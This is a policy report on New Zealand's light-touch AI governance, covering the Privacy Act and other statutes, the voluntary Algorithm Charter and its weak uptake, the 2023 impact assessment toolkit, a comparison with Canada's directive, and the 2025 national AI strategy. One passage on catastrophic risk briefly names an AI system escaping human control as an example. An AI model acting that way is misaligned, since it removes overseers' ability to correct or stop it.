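# New Zealand's light-touch AI strategy and its small AI safety community

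## How AI is governed in New Zealand

New Zealand has about five million people and no developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its companies and government agencies use models that foreign firms build, such as those behind Microsoft's Copilot. *New Zealand's AI Strategy* (2025), from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), reflects this reliance by focusing on adopting and applying AI rather than building foundational models domestically. New Zealand's choices so far have therefore been much more about how people there may use AI than about how anyone should build it.

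New Zealand's Parliament has passed no AI-specific law. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, bans some uses of AI and puts duties on those who supply or deploy high-risk systems. New Zealand relies on older general statutes, voluntary commitments by government agencies and a good deal of guidance. This is usually called a "light touch" approach, and the lawyers Massey, Pool and Hemingway use the term in *AI and Privacy in New Zealand* (2026). It means that the government uses existing law and adds rules only when someone shows a need. At a seminar in March 2024, the director of the Brainbox Institute, a think tank on law and technology, said he did not expect a New Zealand AI Act. He thought such a law would be hard to write and would give a small country little influence, and that AI companies might leave the market.

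### What the general laws do

The Privacy Act 2020 has the widest reach. Its 13 information privacy principles govern how anyone, from a ministry to a landlord, collects, uses and shares information about identifiable people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2023) applies them to every stage of building and using an AI tool, from gathering the training data to acting on the output. For example, a business that collected customers' details for one purpose generally cannot reuse them to train a model for another. In its fuller guidance, *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles*, the Office treats invented information about a real person, including deepfake images, as personal information and applies the principles to tools supplied by overseas organisations. The Commissioner can also issue binding codes, such as the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which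 requires organisations to assess whether facial recognition and similar techniques are proportionate before using them, as Massey and colleagues explain.

The Human Rights Act 1993 forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex and race in areas of life such as employment and housing. It applies equally whether an employer's recruitment software or a manager marks women down. The Bill of Rights Act 1990 protects civil and political rights against the state. *Governance and accountability*, part of MBIE's voluntary guidance for businesses, lists both statutes alongside company, consumer, copyright and media law.

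The Fair Trading Act 1986 prohibits misleading and deceptive conduct in trade. The Commerce Commission, which enforces it, issued guidance on AI in November 2026. The Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said a business is responsible for the outcome whether a person, an algorithm or an AI system made the decision (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand warns businesses AI won't shift legal risk*). A company may therefore be liable when its chatbot misleads a customer, and the penalty can reach $600,000 for each breach (Strydom, 2026, *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers*). The Commission also enforces the Commerce Act 1986, which covers cartels. MBIE's guidance gives a hypothetical example in which three makers of smart thermostats adopt the same pricing software, which pools their private data and recommends uniform prices. The firms risk a criminal charge even though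 they never spoke to one another.

Unlike those statutes, the Official Information Act 1982 binds government but not business. It gives anyone in New Zealand the right to ask for information the government holds. *Rules and best practice in NZ for algorithm and AI system delivery*, a survey of the rules that agencies must follow, ranks sections 22 and 23 of the Act as the most significant constraint on government AI. Section 22 lets people see the internal rules behind decisions, and section 23 lets them demand the reasons for a decision that affected them personally. In response to a section 23 request, the agency must set out the facts it relied on, where it got them and how they led to the conclusion. A rough explanation put together afterwards is not enough. An agency that let a model decide someone's claim and could not explain the result would break the Act.

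Journalists also use the Act to find out what agencies are doing with AI. The public broadcaster RNZ learned through such a request that MBIE had stopped work in March 2026 on an AI policy for its own staff (Pennington, 2026, *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*). MBIE took more than 100 working days to answer, five times as long as it should have.

A few statutes come closer to regulating AI directly. Their clauses on "automated electronic systems" allow a system to make decisions that the law otherwise reserves for a named official. Usually, the system must be reasonably reliable, a human alternative must remain available and the agency must consult the Privacy Commissioner. Parliament writes these clauses separately for each agency. The Law Commission (2026), an independent body that advises on law reform, found no overarching law, standards or guidance on how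 agencies should automate decisions lawfully and consistently. It is now reviewing the matter at the justice minister's request, and plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The review's terms of reference exclude the regulation of AI in general.

### The bodies that matter

MBIE, the business ministry, is one of the largest agencies in government, with almost 20 ministerial portfolios. It published the 2025 strategy and the guidance for businesses, so it shapes what the government tells businesses about AI. MBIE told RNZ that it had dropped its staff policy on AI to "normalise" the tools and manage them through existing technology oversight.

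The Government Chief Digital Officer leads AI work within government, setting standards for digital systems and maintaining the Public Service AI Framework and its accompanying guidance on generative AI. The role used to sit in the Department of Internal Affairs. Since 1 April 2026 its functions have belonged to a new Government Digital Delivery Agency within the Public Service Commission, and Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, holds the title, according to the introduction to *The future state of digital public services for New Zealanders* (Roche, 2026). A review commissioned by Roche found that the agency costs about $42 million a year and has around 170 staff, but has limited influence over what other agencies fund, design and buy. *Sir Brian Roche says digital delivery system needs reset* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the review also found public sector AI work to be fragmented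 compared with that of Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

The Government Chief Data Steward, based at Stats NZ, the statistics agency, promotes the ethical use of data across government. The Data Steward looks after the Algorithm Charter, a 2020 set of commitments by agencies on how they use algorithms. They also look after a toolkit for algorithmic impact assessment, which is a structured review of an algorithm's possible harms and safeguards before an agency uses it. Everything the Data Steward issues on algorithms is voluntary.

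The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is a regulator with legal powers. The Commissioner has partly agreed with the government on whether a new statute is needed. According to the law firm Duncan Cotterill's summary in *New Zealand's Regulatory Approach to AI and Steps NZ Businesses Should Take*, the Commissioner thought the country did not need an AI-specific law yet but did need quick clarification of how existing laws apply.

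The AI Forum New Zealand, the industry's association, worked with MBIE on a map of the organisations that use and invest in AI across the country.

None of these public bodies exists mainly to deal with AI, and an official who wants to know the rules has to look in several places. *Responsible AI in action*, the Ministry for Regulation's guidance for regulators, refers readers to the Public Service AI Framework, the Chief Digital Officer's guidance, the Algorithm Charter and the Privacy Act.

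### The Treaty

The Treaty of Waitangi (te Tiriti o Waitangi in Māori) is an 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, and its English and Māori texts differ on authority. In the English text, the chiefs cede sovereignty to the Crown and keep possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property. In the Māori text, which most of the chiefs signed, they grant the Crown *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and keep *tino rangatiratanga* (full chiefly authority) over their lands, villages and *taonga* (treasures). Under the English text, Māori have whatever rights over data Parliament chooses to give them, but under the Māori text, if data from or about Māori is a taonga, the Crown never gained authority over it. *Rules and best practice in NZ for algorithm and AI system delivery* takes the second view, citing a report of the Waitangi Tribunal, the commission that inquires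 into Crown breaches of the Treaty. The government's advice site for small firms, in *Know your privacy responsibilities*, tells owners that Māori should govern Māori data, but the government has not required its own agencies to follow the principles that Māori data experts drew up for this purpose. The Public Service AI Framework identifies the Treaty as constitutional context, but the generative AI guidance that the same office released alongside it does not mention the Treaty, as *The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework* points out.

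### Timeline

*Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (Jones) traces the Charter back to a 2018 government review. Most of the activity since then dates from 2025 and 2026.

- 2018: The government reviews how its agencies use algorithms.
- 2019: The government sets up a Data Ethics Advisory Group.
- 2020: The statistics minister, James Shaw, launches the Algorithm Charter, which more than 20 agencies have already signed.
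- May 2023: The Office of the Privacy Commissioner issues its first expectations on generative AI.
- February 2024: The minister Judith Collins says there will be "no extra regulation at this stage", in a remark that the Brainbox Institute later quoted.
- July 2024: A Cabinet paper sets out the light-touch approach.
- July 2025: MBIE publishes the national AI strategy.
- September 2025: AI researchers publish an open letter calling for regulation.
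- March 2026: MBIE drops its internal AI policy and tries out AI for drafting ministerial letters, as Pennington reported.
- 1 April 2026: The Chief Digital Officer's functions move to the Public Service Commission.
- 21 April 2026: The Law Commission announces its review of automated decisions by government.
- May 2026: The minister Nicola Willis announces 8,700 public sector job cuts, a plan that depends on much more AI, according to RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026).
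- July 2026: Roche releases the review of digital delivery.
- 7 August 2026: The Human Rights Commission (2026) calls for an approach to AI based on human rights and the Treaty.
- 9 September 2026: The Labour Party promises an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, as reported in RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).
- 27 November 2026: The final count of the 7 November election gives neither bloc a majority, and Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) describes Christopher Luxon as caretaker prime minister.

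### Present harms, catastrophic risk and the four positions

Some people who worry about AI in New Zealand are concerned with the harm it already does to particular people, through biased decisions, leaked medical records, deepfakes, and falsehoods stated confidently in official letters. MBIE's trial of AI drafting gave a small example of the risk of falsehoods. Seven people used Copilot to write replies for ministers. Copilot's output included fabricated information, and at the review stage most staff accepted the first draft or changed little.

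Others have in mind catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a national, global or civilisational scale, up to human extinction. The usual examples are an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon and one that escapes human control. The general laws suit smaller harms much better, since they mostly depend on a victim who can complain and a person or business that a New Zealand regulator can reach. They also tend to apply only after something has gone wrong. The Commerce Commission observed in its *Q and As AI webinar* that the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act both deal with conduct after it has occurred, whereas newer AI laws overseas set rules in advance.

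The line is not sharp, and many people care about both sides of it, but it does affect what they ask for. When debate grew in September 2026 over whether countries should slow AI development, New Zealand researchers in computing and law thought a global pact would be difficult to secure, according to *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026). They wanted a national AI office or institute, clearer regulation at home and a stronger voice in international talks, and they pointed to deepfakes and discrimination as harms already happening.

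Four groups hold different positions on these questions. The outgoing government holds that existing law already covers AI and that the greater danger for New Zealand is adopting it too slowly. Many academics want binding rules and, like the Labour and Green parties, a central office to oversee AI. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty hold that data from or about Māori should be subject to Māori authority, whatever else the Crown decides about AI. A small AI safety community, which works mainly on catastrophic risk, argues that New Zealand should prepare for disasters that frontier AI could cause, even though the country builds no frontier AI.

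## The Algorithm Charter and how agencies have kept it

Twenty-one government agencies signed the Algorithm Charter in late July 2020, promising to use algorithms fairly and openly. No law required them to sign, and no one can penalise an agency that breaks its promise. The charter is therefore the best evidence New Zealand has on whether voluntary rules change what agencies do. It doesn't cover companies, so it is much weaker evidence of how businesses would behave.

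In Stats NZ's *An Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), the officials who designed the Charter explained to the statistics minister, James Shaw, why it was voluntary. Some agencies already had well-developed checks on their algorithms, while others had no support. A voluntary charter would give clear expectations to agencies that wanted them, without dictating to those that had their own methods. The officials thought existing accountability would be enough to hold agencies to their commitments. Each chief executive would sign personally and already answered to the head of the public service, and the Ombudsman and the Privacy Commissioner could investigate complaints.

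The government's public argument for the charter was about trust. In *New Algorithm Charter a world-first*, Shaw argued that people who trusted government algorithms would let agencies do more with data. Jones, a deputy chief executive at Stats NZ, added that no one could predict how agencies would use algorithms in future, but that the government could build a culture of ethics and openness around them. If the supporters were right, agencies should since have become more consistent with one another and more open with the public, with little burden on themselves.

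### From a stocktake to a signature

The Charter grew out of Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018), the first survey of algorithms across New Zealand's government. Fourteen agencies answered a standard set of questions in June and July 2018. Their algorithms ranged from software that plans more than 2,200 school bus routes to tools that estimate how likely an offender is to return to prison. The assessment focused on "operational algorithms", which make or materially inform decisions that significantly affect people. It gave less attention to models used only for research and policy, and to "business rules", such as a formula that calculates weekly pay from hours worked.

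Stats NZ concluded that people, not computers, made almost all significant decisions, and that agencies used a range of safeguards with little consistency. The agencies reported on their own practices, so the reassuring finding about human decision-making depends on how candid they were.

Shaw released a draft charter for consultation on 17 October 2019. It had ten points, covered only operational algorithms and gave agencies five years to improve. They would:

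- explain how algorithms informed significant decisions, or say why they could not
- embed a *te ao Māori* perspective (a Māori view of the world)
- take account of communities such as Pasifika and disabled people
- consult groups with an interest in an algorithm
- publish how they collected and stored data
- give out technical information on request
- build privacy, ethics and human rights into development and purchasing
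- check regularly for unintended effects such as bias
- have peers review those checks
- explain who was responsible for automated decisions and how to appeal to a human.

The consultation drew 34 submissions, 22 of them from organisations. About two-thirds welcomed a charter as an important step, but 14 said the government would need to do more to earn trust. Ten wanted a body to advise or oversee agencies. Transparency International's New Zealand branch asked for a central register of government algorithms, the University of Auckland suggested impact assessments, and Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, warned that a voluntary charter was highly likely to fail.

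Some agencies that were large users of data objected, telling officials that reviewing their existing algorithms would take too many resources and might stifle innovation. The heads of the two intelligence agencies considered their existing oversight sufficient. Officials worried that a wide scope would discourage agencies from signing. In February 2020 they proposed that the Charter cover every new algorithm immediately and every existing one after five years, and suggested that the Chief Data Steward could publish a quarterly list of the new ones. The final text included neither the list nor the timetable, which officials replaced with a risk test that each agency would apply to itself.

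In *Finalising the work*, a Stats NZ briefing from shortly before the charter's launch, officials predicted that civil society groups would object to agencies judging their own risks. The officials argued that agencies had the public's interests in mind and knew the most about the harm their algorithms might do. They promised a review after a year.

The police, the Ministry of Health and MBIE took part in the 2018 assessment but were not among the 21 agencies that signed the Charter at its launch. All three have since signed. The Charter's official page now lists 29 signatories, but not the Customs Service, which also took part in 2018.

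### What the agencies promised

A signatory agrees to assess how its algorithms affect people and then, depending on the risk, to keep six commitments. The Charter's final text sets them out as follows:

- Transparency: explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions. This may include plain-English documentation, information about the data and processes, and details of how the agency collects, secures and stores data.
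- Partnership: embed a te ao Māori perspective in developing and using algorithms, consistent with the principles of the Treaty.
- People: identify and engage with people who have an interest in algorithms, and consult those whom the algorithms affect.
- Data: understand the limits of the data, and identify and manage bias.
- Privacy, ethics and human rights: have peers regularly review algorithms for unintended consequences, and act on what they find.
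- Human oversight: name a contact for public inquiries, provide a way to challenge or appeal decisions, and explain what part humans play in them.

Some of these commitments are firmer than in the draft and some are looser. Agencies now commit to providing a route of appeal, whereas the draft only had them explain which routes existed. But the final version drops the draft's promise of technical information on request. It still mentions information about data and processes, but only in a list of things that transparency "may include", so an agency can publish none of it and still claim to have kept the commitment. The text also leaves Māori data sovereignty for separate consideration.

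The Charter does not define "algorithm". Its drafters reasoned that the harm depends on what an agency uses an algorithm for, and hardly at all on the technique. A two-line rule that wrongly stops someone's benefit does more damage than a neural network that mislabels archive photographs. Some submitters also feared that a narrow definition would suggest that agencies could be less careful with anything outside it. The drawback is that an agency with hundreds of automated processes has to work out for itself which ones count, though the drafters meant the risk test to help with that.

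### How the risk matrix works

The Charter's test is a grid called a risk matrix. An agency first rates the likelihood of harm, or how often the algorithm might have an unintended harmful effect in normal operation. "Probable" means often, "occasional" means at some time, and "improbable" means unlikely but possible.

It then rates the impact as low (isolated and/or not serious), moderate (reaching a moderate number of people and/or moderately severe) or high (widespread and/or serious).

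The two answers together give a risk rating, which determines how far the Charter applies. If the risk is low, the agency *could* apply the Charter. If it is moderate, the agency *should*, and if it is high, the agency *must*.

A hypothetical welfare agency has 100,000 benefit claims and builds a tool that ranks them by how likely they are to contain an overpayment. Each year investigators check the 2,000 top-ranked claims and find nothing wrong with 1,500 of them. The agency suspends payments while it investigates. Wrong flags come up every week, so harm is "probable", and going without income for a month is serious, so the impact is "high". These are the top ratings on both scales, so the tool's risk is high and the agency must apply the Charter. It would have to explain the ranking publicly, consult beneficiaries, test whether the tool flags some groups unfairly, get a peer review and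 offer a way to appeal.

Now suppose a different manager in the same agency fills in the grid for the same software. This manager counts it as a harm when the agency wrongly cancels a benefit for good, but not when it investigates someone. Investigators check every case before the agency cancels a benefit, so the harm is "improbable". It would reach a handful of people out of 100,000, so it is "isolated" and the impact is "low". The tool is at the bottom of both scales, so the agency could choose whether to apply the Charter.

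The second manager has not obviously broken any rule. Because the definitions use "and/or", a severe harm to a few people counts as both low impact (it is isolated) and high impact (it is serious). The Charter does not require anyone outside the agency to check the rating. Even when the rating means the agency "must" apply the Charter, the agency faces no penalty for failing to do so.

### The review after one year

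Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to carry out the promised review and published it as the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). The reviewers interviewed ten outside experts and the 14 agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms. They also sent questionnaires to other agencies, including some that had not signed, and read the relevant documents. Their terms of reference excluded the Charter's wording and voluntary status. They also excluded its outcomes, on the ground that it was too early to measure them. The review is therefore good evidence of what agencies did and thought in the first year, but not of whether the Charter prevented bad decisions.

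Support for the Charter was almost universal, and some agencies changed what they did. The Ministry of Justice put a list of its algorithms online, with the purpose and risk rating of each. The police commissioned and released a stocktake. Some agencies chose simpler, less accurate models because staff could oversee them better, and some began to ask suppliers harder questions about bias. The reviewers could not always tell whether the Charter had caused a change, because agencies were also using several other data ethics frameworks.

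No agency complained that the Charter stifled innovation, which seems to support officials' hope that it would impose little burden. But the reviewers also attributed the lack of complaints to agencies' limited progress. Many signatories had listed their algorithms and rated the risks, but few had gone on to the harder work of applying the commitments to any particular algorithm. One sophisticated user of algorithms had refused to sign because it expected that work to be a burden, although the reviewers thought it might have overestimated the effort.

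Agencies applied the charter inconsistently. Most had interpreted the commitments without knowing what other agencies were doing. They disagreed about what counted as an algorithm, and many did not know what the partnership commitment meant in practice. The few experts in Māori data were fielding requests from one agency after another, often without pay.

Most agencies found the risk matrix simplistic, and some had replaced it with their own tools. Some worried that it was too easy to "game" because agencies scored themselves. When agencies shared case studies, some thought the agency responsible for a key algorithm had rated the algorithm's risk too low.

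The outside experts raised problems that a better matrix would not solve. People who supervise an algorithm tend to become complacent and rely on it too much, which weakens human oversight. People can take privacy complaints to the Privacy Commissioner, but there was no equivalent for challenging a decision informed by an algorithm. No one, including Stats NZ, had a formal role in checking whether agencies complied with the Charter.

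The reviewers scored each of their suggestions from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease. A forum for agencies to share their experience got 5 for importance and 4 for ease. A public register of algorithms got 4 and 2, and an oversight body got 4 and 1. The reviewers also relayed the experts' idea of non-binding audits, like those Archives New Zealand carries out on public records every five years. They thought some more enforcement might be necessary to keep the public's consent, and that this could be done without hindering innovation.

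### The impact assessment toolkit

Stats NZ's main response was a toolkit for algorithmic impact assessment, written by the privacy consultant Frith Tweedie and released in December 2023. Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* replaces the risk matrix with a short threshold assessment, which staff complete first. It asks whether the algorithm is likely to have a "material impact", meaning that it could reasonably be expected to affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services in a real and potentially harmful way. If staff answer "yes" or "unsure" to any screening question, they fill in a long questionnaire on topics such as bias, privacy, security and partnership with Māori. They then write a report on the risks and safeguards, which a senior person uses to decide whether to go ahead.

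The guide's examples show that whether software needs a full assessment can depend on what an agency uses it for. Software that turns handwriting into text doesn't need one if it is used to digitise an archive, but could well need one if it reads application forms for a government service, because people with unusual handwriting might be turned down more often.

This improves considerably on the matrix. The invented benefits tool would easily meet the threshold, because the guide's examples of material impact include a score used to decide eligibility for benefits. The second manager could no longer stay below the threshold by arguing that wrong cancellations are rare, or would at least have to write the argument down and discuss it with privacy, legal and risk staff. But agencies still assess themselves, and Stats NZ lets each one adopt all or only parts of the toolkit. The Charter's official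 page also still directs signatories to the old matrix.

### What became of the recommendations

In *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) checked what the government had done about Taylor Fry's recommendations. None of the three is hostile to the Charter. Johniel Bocacao, who did the underlying research for a master's degree, works at the Accident Compensation Corporation, which signed the Charter, and Alistair Knott gave Stats NZ feedback on the toolkit. The three researchers sorted the recommendations that called for action into seven groups.

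| Recommendation | Progress, according to Bocacao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Better tools for assessing risk, and clearer guidance on scope | Complete, with the 2023 toolkit |
| A forum for agencies to share experience | Complete; it meets quarterly, with no public update since September 2023 |
| Guidance on partnership with Māori | Partial; a Māori organisation, Te Kāhui Raraunga, wrote its own model for governing AI |
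| Technical help with bias and human oversight | Partial; a Ministry of Social Development guide covers older kinds of machine learning |
| New ways to involve citizens and measure trust | No public sign of progress |
| An oversight body | No public sign of progress; a new expert panel on AI has no oversight powers |
| A register of algorithms, updated every year | No public sign of progress; officials have promised a central AI register by 2027 |

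Two of the seven items are complete, two are partly complete and three have nothing to show, which is weak progress for four years. Even that may be an overcount. The Ministry of Social Development's guide dates from October 2021, two months before Taylor Fry finished the review, so it can hardly be a response to it.

The three recommendations that made no progress were a register, an oversight body and a way to measure public trust. Taylor Fry had rated each 4 out of 5 for importance but only 1 or 2 for ease, so difficulty is part of the explanation. But these three would also have let outsiders judge agencies' work, whereas the two finished items help agencies do that work. Agencies have little reason to volunteer for outside scrutiny, and the Charter gives no one the power to require it.

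The record on openness is worse. Bocacao and colleagues found that no agency had published a completed algorithmic impact assessment in the two years since the toolkit came out. Agencies that had brought in AI tools had done only privacy impact assessments, which cover personal information but not whether an algorithm is fair or accurate. In December 2025 the researchers searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found only one agency-wide stocktake that an agency had compiled itself. It came from the Ministry of Justice, which Taylor Fry had held up as an example in 2021.

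A website search can miss documents with unexpected titles, and agencies release some assessments when people request them under the Official Information Act. An agency might also complete an impact assessment and keep it internal. The search results are therefore strong evidence that the Charter has not made agencies open, but weaker evidence about how carefully they examine their algorithms in private.

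MBIE's conduct in 2026 suggests that signing the Charter can have little influence inside an agency. In the month it dropped its policy on staff use of AI, MBIE received a recommendation to expand AI "across all common processes", Pennington reported. Staff had raised concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori data sovereignty when commenting on the draft, and MBIE did not tell them it had abandoned the work. This did not breach the Charter, which does not require an AI policy, but it left staff with no rule to cite when they raised concerns that the Charter addresses.

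Bocacao and colleagues think general statutes already impose the right duties on agencies, above all the Official Information Act with its right to reasons. They do not conclude that government AI needs a new law, although one of them, Andrew Lensen, also helped write the September 2025 open letter calling for regulation. They want a single technical manual for government systems to replace the scattered guidance, modelled on the information security manual agencies already use. The security manual combines mandatory and recommended controls, and an agency that skips a recommended one must document and accept the risk. They also want agencies to post their assessments on the government's open data site, which would need little more than a new tag.

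### Canada's mandatory version

Shaw called the Charter a world first. Bocacao and colleagues think the claim was fair, but note that Canada's federal government already had comparable rules. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making is mandatory for the departments it covers.

The charter and the Canadian directive cover many of the same subjects, but the directive is much more specific. Both call for agencies to explain decisions, and the directive also describes what a sufficient explanation contains. Both call for human oversight, but the directive allows low-impact systems to run without a person directly involved. The directive also specifies which impact levels require peer review and who is qualified to do it, with more expertise needed as the stakes rise. A Canadian department with a tool like the hypothetical one would also have to publish its impact assessment on the government's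 open data portal. New Zealand agencies may publish impact assessments but don't have to, and they have published none.

Canada has also kept its rules up to date. It completed four reviews of the directive, two of them after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Over the same period, New Zealand partly carried out the findings of one review. Stats NZ had not announced any review of its toolkit when Bocacao and colleagues wrote in March 2026.

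The Charter is broader than Canada's rules in some respects. Its signatories promise to engage with affected communities, while Canada requires this only if an impact assessment shows a need for it. They also promise to embed an indigenous perspective, which has no Canadian equivalent. Many New Zealand agencies did not know how to do this, so part of the Charter's extra breadth exists only in its text.

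The comparison supports the fairly narrow conclusion that agencies publish assessments when required to, but have not done so when invited. Bocacao and colleagues compared the rules and how well each government maintained them, but did not measure whether Canadians get better decisions. Agencies can fill in a mandatory form badly, and a published assessment helps only if someone reads it.

### The 2025 framework and the promised register

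Agencies also have newer guidance alongside the Charter, most of it from a different office. The Government Chief Digital Officer's 2025 *Public Service AI Framework* applies to every form of AI in the public service. Its five principles, taken from the OECD, are inclusive and sustainable development, human-centred values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Under the transparency principle, agencies should publicly disclose when they use AI systems, how they developed them and how the systems affect outcomes, as far as is relevant. They should also enable anyone affected by a system's output to understand how the system produced it.

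An agency that followed this framework would be more open than most Charter signatories are now. But the framework is explicitly non-binding, and it has no equivalent of the matrix or the threshold assessment to show an agency where to begin. It remains current as part of the national AI strategy.

The need for some public record has since grown. In a 2024 government survey, 37 of the 50 agencies that replied had at least one use for AI, and they reported 108 in total, according to ITP's *Govt’s plan on a page for public sector AI*. Most were internal, such as automating routine tasks. People would need a list of these uses, rather than a total, to find out whether an algorithm ranked their own claim.

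Experts have recommended such a list since at least 2019, and political parties later pledged public registers of their own. The official commitment is in the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*, a one-page plan that also includes an annual survey, a toolkit for checking AI systems and a scheme for certifying their safety. Bocacao and colleagues describe the commitment as a central AI register by 2027. The plan itself describes only a central hub where agencies can share AI resources, including "registries", and gives the hub's purpose as driving the use of AI. It does not mention public access, so officials could meet the 2027 deadline in full with a register that only other officials can see.

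## The case for a light touch and the 2025 strategy

Ministers argue that existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do, and that new rules would discourage businesses that are already slow to adopt it. Officials reasoned in much the same way about government agencies when they made the Algorithm Charter voluntary. Ministers made their case to Cabinet in June 2024 and June 2025, then to the public in the July 2025 strategy.

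### What ministers decided in 2024

Judith Collins, then the minister for both science and digital government, took the first paper, MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee. She wrote that businesses were slow to adopt AI partly because they did not know what rules were coming, and she proposed to reassure them. In her view, the government should consider regulating only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks". Even then, it should start with existing laws and favour quick tools (such as guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements) over a standalone AI Act.

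Collins's first reason was that privacy, consumer and human rights laws are mostly technology-neutral, meaning they apply whatever tool a business uses. The second was that AI has so many uses that a statute written around "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" might cover far too much. A law on AI in hospitals, for example, could put the same duties on software that reads scans and software that plans rosters.

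The case for a light touch is largely about timing. A premature law immediately imposes costs on every firm it covers, including those whose use of AI would never have hurt anyone. If its drafters misjudge the technology, businesses must follow flawed rules until Parliament amends them. A government that waits can see which harms occur and copy rules that have worked elsewhere. In the meantime, it has statutes that courts and regulators already know how to apply. New Zealand builds no frontier models, so it also gives up little influence over them by waiting.

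Waiting works less well if a harm is hard to undo or if no one is looking for it. Collins did not define "acute", which could mean severe, imminent or both, and thousands of slightly unfair automated decisions might never count as acute. Her paper also gave no agency the job of deciding when a risk had become acute.

The test also has less official standing than its frequent quotation suggests. According to the minute of the committee's 26 June 2024 meeting, ministers agreed to a "proportionate and risk-based approach" that uses existing mechanisms in preference to a standalone Act. The committee did not adopt the words about innovation and acute risks, which come from Collins's argument for that decision. A later minister could propose AI rules on other grounds without reversing anything in the minute.

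To show that regulatory uncertainty was holding firms back, Collins cited a survey by the accounting software company Xero in which 78% of New Zealand small businesses worried that AI was outpacing regulation. That worry could just as easily be a reason to regulate, so the survey is weak support for a light touch.

The committee noted the Privacy Commissioner's call to clarify quickly how existing laws apply, but recorded only that agencies "may consider" the question. A year later, in a comment his office had inserted in the second Cabinet paper, MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), he wrote that he had yet to see any analysis of where existing rules worked well and where they left gaps. He thought some gaps were already known, and proposed updating the Privacy Act. The light-touch approach depends on existing law being good enough, and ministers had adopted it without showing the regulator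 most concerned that anyone had checked. His criticism carries particular weight because he agreed with ministers that an AI-specific law could wait.

### Adopting AI instead of building it

Shane Reti, who took over the science portfolio from Collins, presented the second paper, and Cabinet approved the strategy on 30 June 2025. Reti told his colleagues that businesses were best placed to decide how to use AI. He also wanted a strategy for the sake of having one. New Zealand was the only country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, without a national AI strategy. It ranked 40th of 188 countries on one index of AI readiness and 35th of 36 on another, and many such indices give credit for having a strategy. Reti described the strategy as symbolically important and the guidance for businesses as equally important in practice.

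MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is subtitled "Investing with confidence". MBIE officials used AI to help research and draft it, which Reti presented as a way to "walk the talk".

The strategy's central choice is for New Zealand to become a sophisticated adopter of AI. Building a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind ChatGPT, often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires enormous datasets that big technology companies control. A small country would spend heavily and probably still fall behind. If its firms buy access to foreign models instead, they can benefit sooner and focus on products that draw on local expertise. One of MBIE's examples is Halter, a US$1 billion company that combines AI with wearable devices for cattle.

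Even critics mostly accept this. In *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, agreed that New Zealand could not build new generative AI systems but could build services around them. In the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*, Adrian Clark of the University of Canterbury also supported the focus on adoption, although he thought New Zealand could still compete in research on other kinds of AI.

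But a country that imports AI still has to decide how to regulate it. Lensen gave the example of an AI healthcare system designed in the United States, which might work badly for New Zealand's population, and for Māori in particular, unless someone tested it locally. A country that builds no models of its own has no control over how developers train the ones it imports, so its main protection is checks at the point of use.

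### The four barriers

The strategy names four barriers to adoption and sets one action against each.

| Barrier | What MBIE says about it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory uncertainty | Some firms are unsure how current law applies and what may be added | A commitment to "stable and enabling policy" |
| Perceived complexity, ethics and risk | Firms worry about privacy, security, bias and their own lack of expertise | Voluntary guidance for businesses |
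| Lack of understanding and perceived value | 97% of workers had heard of AI, but only 34% could clearly explain it | Publishing the strategy |
| Lack of skills | 43% of non-users in one survey gave lack of expertise as their main reason | University courses, training subsidies and business mentors |

The first action is the core of the light touch. MBIE promises businesses stability, but it also promises to update existing laws "as and when needed". A firm that fears new rules learns that the government does not want a new Act, but it cannot tell which existing Act might change or when. The promise also does little for a firm that is unsure what the Privacy Act already requires of its chatbot, so the guidance has to answer that question.

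Lensen replied that there were few barriers to begin with, since New Zealand had hardly any AI rules for the government to remove. If he is right, a promise not to add rules will change little.

The second barrier combines ethical problems with "perceived" ones. Guidance is a sensible remedy when firms overestimate the dangers, but the owner of an AI system that discriminates needs a reason to fix it, and a reassuring document could make matters worse. Collin Bjork, a communication scholar at Massey University, said the government had offered no practical steps to ensure safety and ethics. He also disputed the premise that existing law was adequate, pointing out that other countries had passed media laws to regulate the big technology companies while much of New Zealand's legislation was out of date.

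Cabinet had agreed that the strategy would commit the government to rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD", but the published version leaves this out. The commitment would have been a looser limit than it sounds, because ministers did not name the comparators and many OECD members belong to the European Union, where the AI Act applies.

### How the strategy uses the OECD principles

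The strategy's ethical content comes mostly from the five OECD AI Principles, which the Public Service AI Framework also uses. The principles come with five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and preparing for changes in the labour market.

Reti wrote that the strategy "confirms" New Zealand's adoption of the principles, which the country had already endorsed before Collins's 2024 paper. They appeal to the government because its partners share them and following them adds little burden. Collins's paper explains that no one enforces them, although the OECD expects countries to act on them and reviews their progress. MBIE says adopting them requires no "additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law".

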